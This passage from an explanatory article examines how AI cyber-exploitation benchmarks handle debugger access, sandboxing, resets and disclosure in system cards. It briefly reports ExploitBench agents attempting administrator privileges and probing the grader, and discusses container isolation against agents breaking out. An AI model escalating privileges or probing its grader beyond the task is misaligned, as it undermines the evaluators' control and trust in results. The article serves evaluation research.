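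Agents can also follow the build instructions in the source to make their own copy of the program and test it, as Wang and colleagues saw some do. An agent with a debugger could inspect that copy, but the offsets it measured could be wrong for the graded program if it built the copy with a different compiler or settings.

Other tools depend on which agent program the tester chooses. Four such programs, all running GPT-4.1, each solved between 7.2% and 9.4% of the tasks, and together they solved 18.4%. The combined figure is higher partly because it counts four attempts instead of one, so it doesn't show how much the programs' tools differed.

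CyberGym can also give the agent runtime information as text. One of its easier levels adds the list of function calls from a known crash, which a debugger would show. This raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 9.4% to 13.1%, although the agent had no new way to inspect the program.

### ExploitGym's remote target

Like CyberGym, ExploitGym separates the agent from the graded target, but it gives the agent more material. It supplies the compiled program or kernel image and the script that launches it, along with the source and build instructions, so the agent can study the program it will attack. The remote target holds the secret, and the agent can connect to it repeatedly and ask a controller to reset it. This resembles a common kind of real attack, in which the attacker develops an exploit on a private copy and then uses it on someone else's machine.

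The researchers also disabled the file-reading and system-command functions in the small command-line program that normally comes with V8, because either might reveal the secret without an exploit. For kernel tasks, each connection gets its own virtual machine, and the agent's program runs in a sandbox inside it.

Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that they "do not provide tools specific to vulnerability analysis or exploitation", and say such tools might raise scores. It's unclear whether they count the debugger GDB as one, since ordinary programmers use it too. They don't list a debugger among the things the agent receives.

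A debugger would be especially awkward to set up for the kernel tasks. A program inside the virtual machine can't pause the kernel it runs on, so the agent would have to start a second virtual machine and connect GDB from outside. The agent has the kernel image and the launch script, but its container has only four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Pu and colleagues set this up for their agents in advance.

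Building a new version of V8 is also slow under these limits. An ExploitGym agent can download the build tools, but it must compile the engine on the same four cores within the same two hours. ExploitBench agents, by contrast, start with nine finished builds.

### Tools the agent can install

ExploitGym's agents can install packages from Ubuntu's repositories, which include GDB, so a harness that supplies no debugger may still let agents install one. In CyberGym's published example, the agent found that a program for displaying raw bytes was missing and installed it with one command.

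An agent that never installs a debugger may not have needed one, may not have thought of it, or may have tried to install one and failed. The score is the same in each case, though the recorded commands would at least show whether it tried.

Some ExploitBench agents tried to use administrator rights to install packages, but the container blocked them. In their audit, Lee and Brumley put these attempts in the same category as attempts to learn about the grader, so an agent trying to get another tool can look much like one trying to cheat.

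A list of supplied tools may not match what an agent finds. Wijayadi and colleagues list Valgrind among the tools in the container that runs CyberBinGym's targets, but Codex installed it partway through one run. Codex may have been working in the harness's other container, which holds the disassemblers, or the target container for that task may have lacked Valgrind.

To learn what agents do without a debugger, testers have to forbid it as well as remove it, as Pu and colleagues did.

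### Debuggers that are hard to use

A debugger may be installed and still not work. On Linux, GDB controls another program through the ptrace system call, which a container can block. GDB then opens normally but can't control the target. This may be why the developer in the 2018 Sourceware thread found that GDB needed extra privileges in Docker. Those privileges weaken the barrier between the container and the host machine, so testers worried about an agent breaking out have a reason to withhold them.

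ExploitBench blocks debuggers from the grader's copy of V8, which runs under a separate user account with a Linux setting that stops other unprivileged programs from attaching to it. Lee and Brumley use these protections to prevent an agent from faking code execution from outside the program. The agent can still debug its own copies of V8.

The tool that runs an agent's commands can also make debugging harder. Many of these tools run one command, return its output and end the session, so the agent has to write its debugger commands in advance and rerun the program each time it wants to check something else. Agents can work around this, as they did in CyberBinGym, where they ran thousands of GDB commands through shell tools.

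Pu and colleagues gave their agents dedicated debugging tools instead. Because the debugger pauses the whole machine, a kernel stopped at a breakpoint looks like one that has crashed or hung. Their harness therefore suspends the tools for typing commands into the virtual machine when the kernel reaches a breakpoint. The agent can then tell that the debugger caused the pause, so it has no reason to restart a healthy machine.

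Missing symbols make a debugger slower to use. Symbols are the names of functions and variables, stored in a program with their addresses. With symbols, an agent can tell GDB to stop at a function by name. CyberBinGym's programs have none, so the agent must first find the function's address by disassembling the program. On one task, Codex found a companion program that still had its symbols and used it to help locate the code the patch had changed.

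Time limits on single commands can rule out slow tools. In CyberBinGym, one Codex command that analysed and decompiled both versions of a program took 7.9 minutes. ExploitBench limits each command to 60 seconds, so an agent would have to run a similar analysis in the background, as it would for a long rebuild of V8. In another CyberBinGym run, timeouts interrupted Codex's examination of the heap and used up part of the attempt.

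The time limit on the whole task can also affect results. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Claude Mythos Preview on 24%. A debugger could turn some of these timeouts into successes if it saved the agent an hour of guessing, or cause more timeouts if it took an hour to set up.

Slow resets also limit how many fresh attempts an agent can make. A two-hour limit allows at most 120 if each reset takes one minute, and at most 1,440 if each takes five seconds. Pu and colleagues' snapshots avoid a full restart of the kernel, but researchers don't seem to have measured how many successes are lost to slow resets. The closest reported case is from CyberBinGym's tests with standard protections, where Wijayadi and colleagues attribute part of the fall in exploits to failures in delivering the target service.

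### What developers and governments disclose

AI developers use these benchmarks in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Wang and colleagues note that cards for Claude, Kimi and GLM models have used CyberGym. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names ExploitBench, ExploitGym and tests called OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. If a benchmark has a public paper, readers can look up its usual tools, but this is less useful if the developer changed the settings, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym's time limit.

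The main claim in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is that, "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. OpenAI's safety overview repeats the phrase. The condition is reasonable, but the sentence doesn't specify which tools are needed. The omission matters because almost any attacker can run a debugger on a local copy of a common program, while far fewer can get the source code of a commercial product.

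OpenAI concluded that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. The threshold's definition covers how severe the exploits are, how well protected the targets are and how little human help the model needs, but not the tools it can use. The assessment combined public and private benchmarks with experts' judgements. For a private benchmark, readers depend entirely on the developer to describe what the model could run and inspect.

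Reports of individual demonstrations need the same information. When it released Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered the existing public exploit benchmarks too easy, so it had the model search for new bugs and build exploits for them. Such a demonstration can prove that the model succeeded, but readers can't tell how widely the result applies unless they know what the model was given.

There is less to report about government evaluators. Epoch AI describes a disagreement over Mythos Preview that arose partly because some people were discussing an earlier version. Tests of the April version, which the UK's AI Security Institute also benchmarked, changed the assessment. If readers can confuse two versions of a model, they can easily miss a difference in its debugger access.

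The institute also produces Inspect AI, a testing framework on which Wijayadi and colleagues built CyberBinGym. They saved the agents' tool calls, so they could count how often each agent ran GDB. Governments could publish similar counts without releasing any exploits.

### How much help a test should give

The best reason to supply a debugger is that real attackers usually have one. Anyone can download an open-source program and run it in a debugger. A test that withholds a debugger may understate the risk, as CyberSecEval 2 did with its single-reply format. All five tests in the table use open-source software on Linux, so an attacker could also make the debug and sanitizer builds that ExploitBench supplies. CyberBinGym is more realistic for closed-source products because it provides compiled programs and GDB but no source or symbols.

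Other help is harder to justify. Giving an agent the patch is realistic once the developer has released it, but an attacker looking for an unknown bug has no patch to read. No real target would confirm each primitive as ExploitBench's grader does. A skilled attacker could write similar checks for a local copy, so the grader may mainly save work, but it could help more if the agent is too weak to write them.

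Letting agents reset the target without penalty can also make a test overstate risk. Some of ExploitGym's agents got past address randomisation by guessing the few uncertain bits of an address, and one CyberBinGym exploit opened repeated connections for a similar reason. If each guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right, a single attempt works about 6% of the time, but at least one of 50 independent attempts works about 96% of the time. On a real service, dozens of crashes might alert the operator before any attempt worked.

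Manufacturers often disable the debugging connections on phones, games consoles and industrial controllers before selling them, so an attacker may learn only that the device stopped responding. A test that gives the agent a debugger for such a device would overstate the risk, unless attackers can get a development model or run the device's software in an emulator.

None of the five tests covers such devices, and Wang and colleagues list iOS and Android among the systems missing from ExploitGym. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluator's test that includes real hardware. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. To interpret a failure on a hardware challenge, a reader would need to know whether the model could inspect the device or only send it inputs.

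Testers can give agents different levels of help for different purposes. ExploitGym already has switches for individual defences and for the information the agent receives about a bug. A switch for debugger access would let researchers run the same tasks with and without a debugger and report the difference in results.

### Reading a score when the test supplied no debugger

Building an exploit without a debugger is good evidence of an agent's ability, because a real attacker would probably have one. A failure shows only that the agent didn't build the exploit with the tools and budget it was given. The model might still be able to build it, and an attacker using the model might still succeed.

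Pu and colleagues' results suggest that a debugger would make little difference to an agent that has source code and sanitizer reports and is asked to crash a program. Failure without a debugger is much weaker evidence that the model lacks ability when the task requires arranging objects on the heap of a compiled program.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable when every model had the same tools. But if only the stronger model could have made good use of a debugger, testing without one understates the gap between the models. If a developer adds a debugger to its harness after testing one model and before testing the next, part of the newer model's gain may come from the debugger.

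A report would let readers judge these possibilities if it disclosed the following:

- **The agent's copy of the target.** Could the agent run one, and did it match the graded version? Did it also have debug or sanitizer builds?
- **The debugger.** Did the testers supply it, allow the agent to install it or forbid it?
- **The command tool.** Could it keep a debugger session open, and what limits applied to time and output?
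- **Resets.** How long did a clean restart take, and how many attempts could the agent make on the graded target?
- **Other help.** Did the agent have source code, symbols, a patch, a triggering input or responses from a grader?
- **Actual use.** In how many successful and failed runs did the agent open the debugger?

Testers should also check that the debugger works in the agent's environment. They can use the agent's command tool inside its container to start the target, stop it at a known function and read a value they already know. This takes a few minutes for a simple program. If they skip this check, they may report that the agent had a debugger when ptrace was blocked.
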